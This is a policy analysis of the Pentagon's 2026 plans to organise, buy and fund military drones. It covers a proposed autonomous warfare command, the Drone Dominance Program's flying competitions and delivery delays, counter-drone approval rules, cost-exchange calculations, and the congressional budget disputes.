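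Money is the other limit, because the secretary can shift funds between programmes only as far as Congress allows, and the Pentagon used up goodwill in Congress when it shifted funds for Replicator. The next secretary could also withdraw any delegated powers with a memo. That risk may matter more to a company deciding whether to build a drone factory than what the headquarters is called.

### The Senate's temporary command

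The Senate Armed Services Committee had a similar idea because its staff were concerned that the Pentagon was buying drones without units to use them. Its June 2026 bill would allow a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command led by a four-star officer (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Hegseth's office for buying drones followed about three weeks later, as *The Pentagon’s New Drone Czar* in Inside Unmanned Systems notes.

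The two commands would have the same rank and cover much the same field, but they differ in how long they are meant to last. The Senate's command would get robotic forces started and later hand its work back to the services. Hegseth has talked about a flag, a permanent commander and careers for "a new generation of autonomous warfighters" in his command, and has given no date for closing it.

The senators' version makes sense if the main obstacle is that the services are slow to adopt new things. In that case, the Army would no longer need another headquarters to push it once it had drone battalions, instructors and a promotion path. The senators' version makes less sense if the obstacle is permanent, for instance if every service will always prefer its own control software or always cut drones first when a ship runs over budget. Section 161 also defines a unified combatant command as one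 with "broad, continuing missions", which doesn't fit an incubator well, though Congress could write a special rule for this one.

Handing the work back to the services would require a test of whether they were ready. The services would have an incentive to say they were ready too early, since they would get their people and money back, while the commander would have an incentive to say they weren't. A fixed end date would avoid that dispute but may fall at the wrong time, so a law might do better to set a review date and require Congress to renew the command if it wants to keep it.

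Hegseth's plan would make an eventual handover easier, perhaps more than he intends. The career fields and component commands would belong to the services, so most of the specialists would stay in place if a later president closed the joint headquarters.

### Other ways to organise drones

A combatant command was one of several options. Before September, the Pentagon had, at least publicly, preferred a sub-unified command, probably under Special Operations Command. That would have been quicker to set up, but its commander would have answered to an officer with other priorities. Special Operations Command buys equipment for raids and small teams, while firing thousands of drones at an invasion fleet requires different machines and many more of them.

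A new military service, rather than a command, could settle the problem of careers because it would recruit its own people and control its own budget, as the Space Force does. But when Congress created the Space Force in 2019, it took over a fairly compact group of satellite and launch specialists. Drones operate in the air, at sea and on land, and they do jobs that pilots, sailors and artillery crews now do. A service for uncrewed vehicles would overlap with all the others, and only Congress could create it.

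A 2025 think-tank report instead proposed a Digital Command that would replace Cyber Command and add electronic warfare and influence operations, according to an account on a George Washington University site. It also proposed a Digital Warfare Corps. The reasoning is that sensors, AI and autonomous machines work as one system, so one command should control the flow of data across all of them. The proposal accounts for jamming, as any drone force must. But it would give one headquarters work ranging from propaganda to attack drones, and people good at one may know very little about the other.

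The Pentagon could also leave drones to the services and rely on the June portfolio office to coordinate their purchases, which would require no new four-star post. The services know how their own units fight, and since June a single office has been able to stop two services from duplicating each other's drone purchases. The case for AUTOWARCOM should therefore rest on what it would add to that office.

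### The argument for one command

The Cipher Brief argues that Congress has authorised specialised commands, such as Space Command and Cyber Command, when the services' separate efforts led to duplication or dangerous gaps. Both problems occur with drones. Two services can pay for similar aircraft with different batteries and control software, while a type of drone that doesn't fit any service's usual work may have no buyer.

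The portfolio office can deal with most of the duplication but can do much less about the gaps, because these mainly involve people rather than equipment. For an attack that combines Navy drone boats, Army aircraft launched from an island and Air Force decoys, someone has to write the procedure, bring the crews together to practise and find problems, such as decoys interfering with the boats' radio link. The portfolio office buys equipment and has no crews. Regional commanders can't easily do this work either, because they mostly receive units after the services have finished training them.

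A separate command would also give drones an advocate. When money is short, each service weighs drones against the aircraft, ships or tanks that its careers and plans are built around. The Navy may be right to choose a destroyer over a thousand drone boats in a given year, but if four services make that choice separately, the country may end up with far fewer drones than any secretary intended. A four-star officer can argue for drones directly to the secretary and Congress. However, there is also reason to be sceptical of that officer's requests, since an advocate for drones will rarely conclude that a problem needs something else.

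### What could go wrong

The Pentagon already has many drone organisations, including the DAWG, the Defense Innovation Unit, the portfolio office, the Navy's own portfolio manager, the Army's planned command and the SOUTHCOM Autonomous Warfare Command. If Hegseth adds a headquarters and component commands without closing anything, a company with a promising drone could have to approach even more offices. AUTOWARCOM might absorb some of these bodies, but the Pentagon has not said which. The case for the command would be more convincing if the Pentagon listed the offices due to close.

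The cost is harder to judge. A combatant command needs staff for intelligence, law, logistics and planning before it contributes any drones. These expenses are still small compared with the spending it would influence. If better coordination saved 1 percent of a $74 billion request, the $740 million saved each year would pay for a sizeable headquarters. But nobody has shown that the command would save that much, and buying drones in a hurry could waste more.

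People may be harder to find than money. Myers lists both funding and force structure, meaning the number and type of units and the people who fill them, as problems for the plan. Congress limits the size of each service, so unless it raises the limit, every soldier who joins a drone unit leaves a place unfilled elsewhere. Advocates can reply that a drone unit might do the work of a larger conventional one. This is plausible for some tasks, such as watching a stretch of coast, but the services would have to give up the conventional units before they saw the benefit.

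The most serious objection is that a separate command could make ordinary units worse at using drones. In July 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to arm combat units with cheap drones and train the whole joint force to fight with them, as he recalled in the Department of War memo of June 2026. On that model, an infantry company treats a small drone much as it treats a mortar, practising with it every week and changing its tactics around it. If a distant command chooses the drone, trains the operators and lends them out for exercises, the company may never learn to rely on drones, and other soldiers may come to think of them as somebody else's job.

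Component commands, service career fields and Hegseth's promise to push decisions down to frontline units would all reduce this risk. A clear division of labour would probably reduce it more. The services could keep small drones used by a single squad or platoon, while AUTOWARCOM took long-range attack drones, swarms from several services, and shared software and radio standards. AUTOWARCOM would then do the work that no single service does well. But its approved mission covers "unmanned capabilities" in general and sets no such boundary.

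### What happened at Special Operations Command and Cyber Command

Congress created Special Operations Command after an attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran failed in April 1980. Several helicopters broke down, and another collided with a transport aircraft, killing eight servicemen. The crews came from different services and had never trained together as a complete force. Congress ordered the joint command in 1986 over the objections of many senior officers, and it opened in 1987.

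Section 167 of Title 10 settles for Special Operations Command the question that Hegseth has left open. The command's main job is to prepare special operations forces, and the regional commander directs their missions unless the president or the secretary decides otherwise. The command also sets training standards, monitors careers, and makes purchases under its own authority. It has a good record on the problem that led Congress to act, as units from different services now train together routinely.

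Special Operations Command has struggled with some kinds of purchase despite having its own buying powers. In the 1990s the military began work on a small submarine to carry SEALs ashore, using special operations money, and planned a fleet of six. It received one, years late and far over budget. A battery fire wrecked the boat in 2008, and the programme ended. The command has done best when adapting existing equipment for a few thousand demanding users. A drone programme that needs hundreds of thousands of machines would require a different skill.

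The rule that limits Special Operations Command to equipment specific to special operations would also be hard to copy. A law giving AUTOWARCOM everything specific to drones would cover equipment in nearly every infantry battalion, ship and air wing, which is another reason to define the new command's share narrowly.

Cyber Command is the closer comparison, because every service uses computers and supplies people to defend or attack them. It started as a sub-unified command under Strategic Command in 2010. Congress ordered its promotion in a law passed in 2016, Trump announced the change in 2017, and it became a full combatant command in 2018. Its buying powers grew more slowly. Congress first let it spend up to $75 million a year on its own purchases, and gave it control over the budget for the military's cyber forces only starting with the 2024 budget year.

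Staffing was a bigger difficulty. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each recruited and trained cyber specialists in their own way, then sent them to a commander who could not make them all meet the same standard or keep them in the job. Critics called for a separate cyber service, and in November 2025 the Pentagon announced another overhaul of how it recruits, trains and retains these specialists. Giving the commander four-star rank had not solved the problem, which suggests that creating AUTOWARCOM may not by itself produce drone crews.

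Older commands also show that the permanence objection is only partly right. The Pentagon closed the first Space Command in 2002, and in 2011 it closed Joint Forces Command, which had run joint training and experiments from Virginia. Congress had given Joint Forces Command a limited, temporary power to buy equipment under section 167a. Defense Secretary Robert Gates decided that the command's work no longer justified a four-star headquarters, and much of that work passed to the Joint Staff. The Senate committee has a similar handover in mind for drones. Special Operations Command would be much harder to close because Congress has written its existence, budget and powers into law. Lasting powers would help AUTOWARCOM do its job but make it hard to close if it did that job badly.

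Cyber Command's early years suggest that the part of the November memo on robotics careers deserves the most attention. The Navy did not create a dedicated career field for cyber officers until 2023, thirteen years after the command began work, and only because Congress required it. West and Strasiser want to give the services their instructions on robotics careers before AUTOWARCOM has a commander. If the services carry them out, the new command could start with the dedicated career fields that Cyber Command lacked at its start. If they delay, a secretary's memo may not be enough to make them act.

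## How does the Pentagon plan to buy and field drones faster?

The Pentagon has already begun changing how it buys drones, without waiting for the new command. Since July 2025, Hegseth has given colonels the power to buy small drones, started a series of flying competitions, put most drone purchases under one manager and ordered faster approvals for equipment that stops enemy drones. Each change shortens part of the usual buying process and weakens a check in that part.

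### Colonels with buying powers

On 10 July 2025 Hegseth signed the Department of Defense memorandum *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, which moved many decisions about small drones from central offices to commanders. It covers drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms), which it says "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes".

Under the memo, an infantry colonel who wants a drone with a better night camera can buy a few now, without waiting for the Army's requirements and budget process, and have soldiers test them. Soldiers may also build their own drones from approved parts, including 3D-printed ones.

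| Step | What the memo ordered | Check it weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Colonels and Navy captains may buy small drones themselves | Review by a central buying office |
| Cybersecurity | The same officers may approve a drone for use if it stays off Pentagon networks | Review by specialists outside the unit |
| Airworthiness | The services exempt small drones, with few exceptions | Certification that an aircraft is safe to fly |
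| Operator training | Each service sets its own standard | A common minimum for all the services |
| Arming | Weapons boards must answer requests within 30 days | Time for a longer safety review |
| Record-keeping | Units count small drones as consumables | A lasting record of each drone |

Many of these checks made little sense for a two-pound drone flying over an empty range but more sense for a 50-pound drone carrying explosives near troops. The memo puts both drones in the same category.

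Central review also stopped units from buying drones that could not work together. The memo relies instead on the Blue List, a catalogue of approved drones, parts and software that any unit may use. A general can approve a large purchase of American drones and add them to the list. The offices that vet foreign or unfamiliar products have 14 days to respond.

Hegseth told the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees the Pentagon's suppliers, to take over the list by January 2026 and check compliance by sampling. The agency has since gathered performance data at a competition on Edwards Air Force Base in California, according to *Army Reserve soldiers enhance Blue List mission at ‘Game of Drones’* (Kaneshiro, 2026).

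The memo provided no new money. It told the services to budget for small drones and to make reasonable efforts to find funds in the meantime, so what a colonel could buy still depended on the services.

### The Drone Dominance Program

Small orders from colonels give a company little reason to build a bigger factory. The Drone Dominance Program is meant to change that by spending about $1 billion on more than 200,000 small attack drones by 2027. According to its website, the program has four phases, roughly six months apart. Each begins with a "Gauntlet", a competition in which military operators fly the companies' drones through practice missions, and ends when the winners have delivered their orders. Companies that lose can enter the next Gauntlet.

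The Gauntlet replaces a long requirements document with a short set of missions, and a written proposal with flight tests. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*, the Gauntlet 1 score combined mission results, the company's readiness to manufacture and ratings from the soldiers who flew the drones. Soldiers therefore had a say before the Pentagon placed a large order, which is unusual. But a few weeks of testing at one base reveal little about how a drone performs in Arctic cold or after a year in storage, which a slower test programme might have examined.

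Gauntlet 1 took place at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February and March 2026. Skycutter, a British company working with a Ukrainian one, won with 99.3 points, ahead of the Californian start-up Neros with 87.5, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). Operators can control Skycutter's drone over a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* reports that the cable can be up to 12.4 miles long.

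Gauntlet 2, held at Fort Carson, Colorado, in late summer, tested long-range strikes and close-quarters fighting separately. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that operators made 1,858 flights with 23 models from 19 companies. All 11 models in the long-range tests reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 percent of drones in Gauntlet 1 had reached 10. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because a model could count as reaching 15 kilometres if it did so on only one of several flights.

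It is also unclear how well the drones worked under jamming. DroneXL (2026) reported in March that the second phase would include jammed radio links and blocked satellite navigation. Perennial Autonomy, which won the long-range contest, says its drones were reliable "under heavily contested conditions", but that is the company's own account.

Companies that rank higher in the Pentagon's drone competition get larger orders. Terrill (2026) reports in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* that the Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros, which won the close-quarters contest, and 8,000 from Perennial, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. It plans to buy about 60,000 from all the winners. Even with those purchases and the highest count of phase-one orders, the last two phases would have to supply more than half of the 200,000 drones. Officials had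 also planned an extra round for bomber drones in October. Terrill expects the third phase to start in spring 2027 and the competition to end that autumn.

The programme planned to pay $5,000 per drone at first and $2,300 later. The lower price seems achievable for a basic model, since the Marine Corps paid $17 million for approximately 8,000 Neros drones in a separate purchase, which Inside Unmanned Systems calculates as about $2,125 each. The Gauntlet orders may be costing more. Terrill puts Neros's earnings from the competitions at roughly $100 million, and its known orders come to about 18,400 drones, or around $5,400 each. The total may include controllers, spare parts or better guidance, so it does not show that the programme has missed its price target. Officials say the Gauntlet 2 drones are cheaper than the first batch, and a published price per drone would make that easy to check.

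### Late deliveries and Chinese parts

Companies had 2.5 months to deliver half of their Gauntlet 1 orders and 4.5 months to deliver the rest. By 25 August, more than five months after the contest, they had delivered 13,440 of 22,320 drones, or 60 percent, according to *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026). Only three of the eleven companies had finished.

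These figures come from the programme's order tracker. They are hard to reconcile with what Travis Metz, the programme's manager, said in a Department of War news article, which was that the department had ordered 30,000 drones. Breaking Defense's *Under ‘Drone Dominance’ push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026) had reported only 20,000 on the tracker in June. Officials may have been counting planned orders as well as signed ones.

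Delivered drones must also pass inspection before the military accepts them. In August, drones from three companies, including Skycutter, were still awaiting inspection. Roblin suggests that inspectors may have found problems with components, or that the paperwork was slow. The inspection is one of the few ordinary checks the programme has kept, and rushing it to raise the number of accepted drones would be a mistake.

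The Pentagon received thousands of drones within half a year of the first contest, while Replicator delivered hundreds in two years. Replicator's drones included larger and more expensive models, so the comparison is rough.

Roblin attributes the delays mainly to a shortage of parts. Russian and Ukrainian factories build millions of small drones a year with cheap Chinese motors, batteries, sensors and chips. US law bars the American military from using such parts, with narrow exceptions for purposes such as research and testing, and American and European suppliers don't yet make enough of them. Officials intended their large orders to create a shortage that would persuade suppliers to expand, and they offered extra orders to companies that delivered early. Neros finished its 2,400 drones first and received an order for 2,000 more.

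The plan may work, but new factories take time and the next order is nearly three times as large. The scoring may not ensure delivery either. Three weeks before the Pentagon named Perennial a winner of Gauntlet 2, the tracker showed no Gauntlet 1 deliveries from the company, which had taken over another company's place. The handover may have confused the records, and Perennial has supplied many drones directly to military units. If the tracker was right, though, the Pentagon gave one of its largest new orders to a company that had not yet delivered the previous one.

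### Ordering from a marketplace

An online marketplace lists drones that a central office has already vetted. A unit that needs twenty drones of a listed type can order them without running its own competition or checking where every chip came from. Under the July 2025 memo, the Blue List was to become a similar, searchable site with users' ratings and results from tests and training.

Buying from the catalogue saves a unit months, but nobody has to check whether the purchase is a good one. A drone with excellent ratings from desert units may be a poor choice for a unit in Alaska. A listing also becomes very valuable to companies, and whoever controls the catalogue can decide which of them get to sell at all.

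In a Department of War memo of 29 June 2026, Hegseth directed the new portfolio manager for unmanned systems to merge the existing drone marketplaces and set the rules for access. No office may open another marketplace without the manager's approval. The Senate's bill for a robotics command would give the command limited powers to buy from marketplaces, DefenseScoop reports. There seem to be no public figures on how much units have ordered through the marketplaces, so it is too early to say how much time they save.

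### One manager for most drone programmes

The marketplaces are a small part of the manager's job. For most weapons, one official decides whether a programme may move from development to production, others handle its contracts and budget, and testers judge whether it works. The June memo gives the portfolio manager a large role in all of these. The manager can:

- decide whether a drone programme moves to its next stage, and when it is ready for mass production
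- choose the office that signs the contracts, or act as the senior contracting official
- direct changes to the services' drone budgets, with the deputy defense secretary settling disputes
- set safety certification standards and oversee operational testing
- stop any system from reaching the field, as far as the law allows

The manager should need to negotiate much less. If a ground robot is ready but the Army has put its money elsewhere, the manager can press for the money, find a contracting office and approve production without having to persuade each office separately. The manager does not control the largest programmes, which include the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, large drones that fly alongside fighter jets, according to Scanlon (2026), in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*.

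The Pentagon's plan weakens the separation between buying a weapon and judging it. Owen West, who now runs both the office and Project Agincourt, has to deliver drones quickly and also decide whether they are safe and ready. His power to stop a faulty system is a safeguard, but he would have to use it against his own programmes. Outside testers could help, but Hegseth cut the civilian staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office from 126 jobs to 30 last year, Scanlon notes.

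In November the Pentagon credited West's office with delivering more than 25,000 systems to Central Command, which directs US forces in the Middle East, at a cost of about $782 million. According to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026), more than 24,000 were for defence against drones. The rest were over 1,300 one-way attack drones and just over 100 uncrewed boats and underwater vessels.

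The numbers are impressive for a region where the United States fought a war this year, but they are weak evidence of the new manager's performance because they cover all of 2026 and the office did not exist until the end of June. Central Command had already announced its first squadron of one-way attack drones in December 2025, according to a photo caption in Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026).

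### Faster approval for drone defences

The defensive equipment came through Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which buys and coordinates the Pentagon's defences against drones. Hegseth created it in August 2025 to replace an Army-led office. Its founding memo, which Small Wars Journal published in part, had it report to the deputy defense secretary and called for a review after 36 months to decide whether to keep it. The task force also took over Replicator's counter-drone work, now called Domestic Shield, according to its *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months With Accelerated Delivery* (2026).

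The task force can buy a jammer quickly, but approvals can delay its use. A base commander who wants to protect parked aircraft needs permission to connect the jammer to a network, permission to use its radio frequencies and a weapons safety review, and the aircraft remain exposed in the meantime. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) warned Hegseth in January about the protection of bases in the United States and its territories.

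Hegseth responded to these delays with a memo that the Pentagon released on 2 October. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) describes its main rules:

- Officials must treat delay as an operational risk. If they have not acted within 30 days, the person who asked notifies the defense secretary's office.
- An official who refuses a request must record the reasons and send them to the task force.
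- Officials may grant temporary or conditional approval when tests show that the risk is low or manageable.
- A single network approval process should take days or weeks for tested systems, where the old ones took months.
- The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same configuration and use, unless a material change creates a new risk.

The last rule is sensible, since a second review of an identical jammer would rarely find anything new. But a jammer that is harmless in the desert might interfere with aircraft near a city airport, so it matters who decides whether the use is "the same". The rule on refusals is more worrying, because it gives cautious officials extra work and a reason to expect complaints. The memo would be more balanced if officials also had to report approvals that turned out badly.

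On 5 November Hegseth signed a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance. The original had assigned a deputy general counsel, a senior lawyer for the portfolio manager's programmes, to coordinate legal help and assist with reviews before fielding. The new version removes that role and sends completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

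The correction also dropped a sentence saying that the task force was part of the portfolio manager's organisation. A day earlier, a Pentagon release had called the task force that organisation's counter-drone unit. The June memo that put it there still appears to be in force. The Pentagon has not explained the change, which may only be a matter of legal drafting. The inspector general is separately examining whether the services follow the task force's rules on testing, buying and using counter-drone equipment (Department of War Office of Inspector General, *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401*, 2026).

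### The cost exchange

The Pentagon's main economic argument for cheap drones is that they improve the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what each side spends to counter the other. In a November release quoted by Newsroom America, it said the deliveries to Central Command were "flipping the battlefield cost-exchange ratio" in America's favour, but it did not give the prices needed to check this.

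The calculation itself is simple. If a defender fires *k* interceptors costing *c* each at a drone costing *a*, the ratio is *kc/a*. Above 1, the defender spends more than the attacker. Take the programme's first target price of $5,000 per drone, and assume that the enemy fires two interceptors at $50,000 each:

2 × $50,000 / $5,000 = 20

The enemy spends $20 for each dollar the United States spends. At the Marine Corps price of $2,125, the enemy spends about $47 per American dollar. If the United States instead sends a $2 million missile, at the low end of the "multi-million-dollar munitions" mentioned in the release, the same two interceptors cost the enemy five cents per American dollar.

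The United States has the opposite problem when it defends itself. Widely quoted estimates put the cost of an Iranian Shahed attack drone at $20,000 to $50,000 and a Patriot interceptor at roughly $4 million. Firing two Patriots at a $40,000 drone therefore costs about 200 times as much as the drone. For this reason, the Pentagon wants cheaper interceptors as well as cheaper drones. A defender who fires two interceptors at a $5,000 drone breaks even only if each costs $2,500 or less.

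A ratio of 200 can still be a bargain, because the formula leaves out the value of what the defender is protecting. If the drone has a 10 percent chance of destroying a $500 million radar, the expected loss is $50 million, so spending $8 million to prevent it makes sense even before counting the people nearby. A high ratio becomes dangerous mainly when attacks continue for weeks and the defender runs out of interceptors or money.

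The comparison with a $2 million missile is also unfair because it ignores range and payload. The missile may fly hundreds of miles with a large warhead, while the Gauntlet 2 drones had to reach 15 kilometres. To use them against ships in the Pacific, the United States would have to bring a boat or aircraft close to the enemy, and part of that cost belongs in *a*. If it takes five small drones to do the damage of one missile, the attacker also has to pay for all five.

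Drones brought down by jamming or a fault before the defender has to fire still cost the attacker money, but they use up no interceptors. If only a share *s* of the drones gets far enough to draw fire, the ratio falls to *skc/a*. In Gauntlet 1, 24 percent of drones reached 10 kilometres. Using that share, the ratio of 20 falls to 4.8, which still favours the attacker. If the interceptors cost $10,000 each, the ratio falls from 4 to 0.96, and the attacker's advantage disappears. The 24 percent comes from a trial of early models, so the figure in combat could be better or much worse.

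A cheap drone that often fails can be more expensive than it looks, so paying more for fibre-optic cable or better guidance may be worthwhile. Neros's winning model can fly itself to a target an operator has selected, which the company says is critical where communications fail.

### Getting drones to squads

In the July 2025 memo, the Pentagon promised every squad (roughly ten soldiers) low-cost, expendable drones by the end of 2026, starting with units in the Indo-Pacific. It does not appear to have published a count of squads that have them.

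The Gauntlet totals can't fill that gap, partly because crews will use up drones in training. If each squad lost one a week, the 13,440 delivered by August would last about 258 squads for a year. Actual losses may be lower, because squads can reuse many drones in unarmed practice and the memo encourages companies to supply simulators. Squads also need warheads. The Pentagon held a separate contest and chose five companies as possible suppliers of warheads for the smallest drones, according to Breaking Defense, but the delivery tracker does not show how many warheads have reached units.

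Hegseth ordered the services to set up experimental drone units by September 2025 and to choose at least three large ranges for training. Major exercises must include drones by 2027. Some units in the priority region have started. Soldiers of the 25th Infantry Division held a live-fire exercise with attack drones in Hawaii in October 2025, and a Marine battalion was flying the Neros Archer near Okinawa in September 2026. But there is little public evidence of how well ordinary squads use their drones. The memo also removed the common training standard, so a soldier whom one service considers qualified may not meet another's requirements.

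## Where would the money come from, and who checks how it is spent?

The Pentagon asked Congress in April 2026 for $54.6 billion for the DAWG in the 2027 budget year, which began on 1 October. The group had received $225.9 million the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes the increase as apparently the largest in one year for any defence office or programme. Only about $1 billion of the request is in the Pentagon's ordinary budget. The other $53.6 billion depends on a reconciliation bill, which Congress has not passed and probably won't pass.

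### What the DAWG's money would buy

Budget officials call the $53.6 billion "Drone Dominance", which is easily confused with the much smaller Drone Dominance Program and its flying competitions. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the money into five parts.

| Part | Request | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Asset purchases | $16.9 billion | Drones, boats and ground robots, in quantities meant to persuade suppliers to expand |
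| Defences against drones | $14.4 billion | Interceptors and other protection, covering more than 250 sites |
| Contested logistics | $13.5 billion | Leased sites, containers and commercial transport to keep drones supplied under attack |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | Software that lets different machines work together |
| Force generation | $4.3 billion | Operators, planners, exercises and upkeep |

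Less than a third of the money would buy the machines themselves. The last line, which is the smallest, covers what Senate staff found missing from Replicator.

The money is also meant to last several years, five according to Todd Harrison, a budget expert at the American Enterprise Institute, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*. Spread evenly, that is about $10.7 billion a year, still nearly fifty times the DAWG's previous budget. The multi-year period makes some popular comparisons misleading. The Cipher Brief, for example, points out that the DAWG request is larger than the Marine Corps's $52.8 billion, but the Marine Corps figure covers one year and the DAWG request covers roughly five.

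### How the $74 billion total fits together

The larger figure of about $74 billion covers the whole department. A slide in the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request* lists $20.6 billion on top of the $53.6 billion for other systems, including the Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the MQ-25, a Navy drone that refuels other aircraft.

The budget documents contain a second figure of about $54 billion, which is easy to mistake for the DAWG request. It covers drones and robots across the department but leaves out defences against drones. DefenseScoop reported that it includes $39.2 billion from the Drone Dominance request, which is the $53.6 billion minus the $14.4 billion for defences. The other figures in this table were calculated by subtraction.

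| | Drone Dominance request | Other budget lines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and robots | $39.2 billion | $14.8 billion | $54.0 billion |
| Defences against drones | $14.4 billion | $5.8 billion | $20.2 billion |
| Total | $53.6 billion | $20.6 billion | $74.2 billion |

The result for defences agrees with the $20 billion ThePrint reported. The DAWG's $1 billion of ordinary money is probably already in the "other budget lines", so adding the full $54.6 billion to the $20.6 billion would count that $1 billion twice.

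### Two ways of providing money

Ordinarily, the House and Senate appropriations committees go through the Pentagon's request line by line each year and write a spending bill. Ending debate on that bill in the Senate normally takes 60 of the 100 votes, so the majority party usually needs some votes from the minority.

Reconciliation starts with a budget resolution, in which both chambers tell particular committees how much they may spend. The armed services committees then write the defence text. The Senate limits debate and can pass the bill by a simple majority. The Pentagon can use the resulting "mandatory" money without a further yearly vote.

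Senate rules also bar reconciliation bills from including most provisions that have little effect on the budget. So a reconciliation bill could pay for AUTOWARCOM, but it probably couldn't give the command the lasting buying powers Hegseth wants.

### Why Senate appropriators objected

The Republican leaders of the Senate Appropriations Committee were among the plan's most prominent critics. In June its chair, Susan Collins, and the chair of its defence subcommittee, Mitch McConnell, said they did not expect the bill to happen. Appropriators saw relying on it as *‘a terrible risk’*, according to the headline of Novelly (2026).

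The dispute is partly about the appropriators' own power, since reconciliation leaves them out. Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat, made a related complaint to Novelly, that the majority could spend more and more on defence "without minority input". The Senate Appropriations Committee also has practical objections, which it sets out in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

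One problem with one-time money is that companies build factories when they expect orders year after year, which a single payment doesn't guarantee. The committee calls the Pentagon's plan to start multiyear munitions contracts this way "at best, a contradiction in terms". Another problem arises when Congress misses its deadlines and keeps the government open with temporary bills, called continuing resolutions or stopgaps. These extend ordinary funding but not reconciliation money, so a programme that relies on reconciliation could run out of money while the rest of the Pentagon stays funded. The committee adds that almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the administration had committed only half of the money.

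The last point is weaker than it sounds, because the 2025 law gives the Pentagon until September 2029 to commit the defence money it provides. The ordinary process has not been very steady either. The committee itself notes that the military spent the whole 2025 budget year under a stopgap, for the first time in its history. A company making drone motors might reasonably prefer a five-year sum already in law to funding that depends on a new budget each year. Its main difficulty would come in the sixth year, when the Pentagon would have a large drone force to maintain and no established budget for it.

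### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Neither bill was law by 7 December. A stopgap was funding the government until 11 December, and Senate leaders were preparing a package to extend it into early 2027 (Rosenberg, 2026, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*). The package may also include the NDAA, but House Republican leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill. Senator Mike Rounds, a member of the appropriations committee, said nobody was talking about finishing the full-year bills (quoted in Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

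The reconciliation bill is in a worse position. By September Congress had not acted on the Pentagon's $350 billion request, according to Breaking Defense's *With reconciliation uncertain, Pentagon eyeing plan to retool FY27 priorities with Congress* (2026). Lindsey Graham, the Senate Budget Committee chair, had promised to introduce legislation but died on 11 July. Federal Budget IQ's *FY27 Appropriations Outlook* expected his death to complicate the effort. The Democrats then won November's midterm elections. They need control of only one chamber to block a reconciliation bill, so Republicans would have to pass theirs before the new Congress meets on 3 January. They are very unlikely to manage it, because they have a House majority of one or two votes and at least one House Republican had already said it was "not happening".

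President Trump repeated his call for a $1.5 trillion defence budget in early December. According to Cohen (2026) in *BGOV Budget*, officials at the same event hoped for a smaller sum, mainly to replace munitions, which the Pentagon's acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, priced at $45 billion. Even that sum is tied to a difficult compromise that would stop funding for offensive action against Iran.

The committees' full-year bills suggest how much money drones would get through the ordinary budget. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* lists $1 billion for the DAWG and $1.4 billion for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which buys drone defences. In November the Senate committee proposed an additional $3 billion for the DAWG and $2 billion for the task force, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. The same bill has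 $40.6 billion for new multiyear munitions contracts, most of the $43.4 billion the Pentagon had wanted from reconciliation, but it covers only a small part of the drone money the Pentagon had wanted.

Byron Callan, a defence analyst at Capital Alpha Partners, had given a reason to expect this when he told Air & Space Forces Magazine that programmes like the DAWG's "don't employ a lot of people who vote", while existing production lines do. The munitions shortage after the war with Iran is also a good reason to put missiles first.

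### What the command could do with the ordinary budget

The House's $1 billion would still be more than four times what the DAWG had before, and more than the roughly $782 million worth of drones and defences that the Pentagon says it delivered to Central Command this year. Harrison thought the Pentagon could ask for $10 billion in the first year "and not really change their plan at all", which would make $1 billion a tenth of what the plan needs.

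Software and crews would each cost around $0.9 billion a year if the Pentagon spread the request evenly over five years. The House figure would cover only one of them and leave nothing for drones or logistics. The Senate's extra $3 billion could pay for both and some equipment. But the Senate committee has divided its money among the services to keep drones a priority for the whole force. The DAWG's leaders, and later the AUTOWARCOM commander, would have to persuade the services to spend the money the way those leaders want, which is close to the situation Hegseth wants to end.

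The stopgap is even more restrictive. It normally holds programmes to last year's rate of funding and forbids new ones, unless Congress writes in an exception. The White House has reportedly suggested extending funding to 31 March 2027. At last year's rate, the DAWG would get about $113 million for the half-year ending on that date.

Hegseth could still open the headquarters with existing staff and the delegated powers Vincent reported. The services would go on buying their own drones, and the commander could try to coordinate them. This would be a real command, but rather weak, because it would have little money to back its advice.

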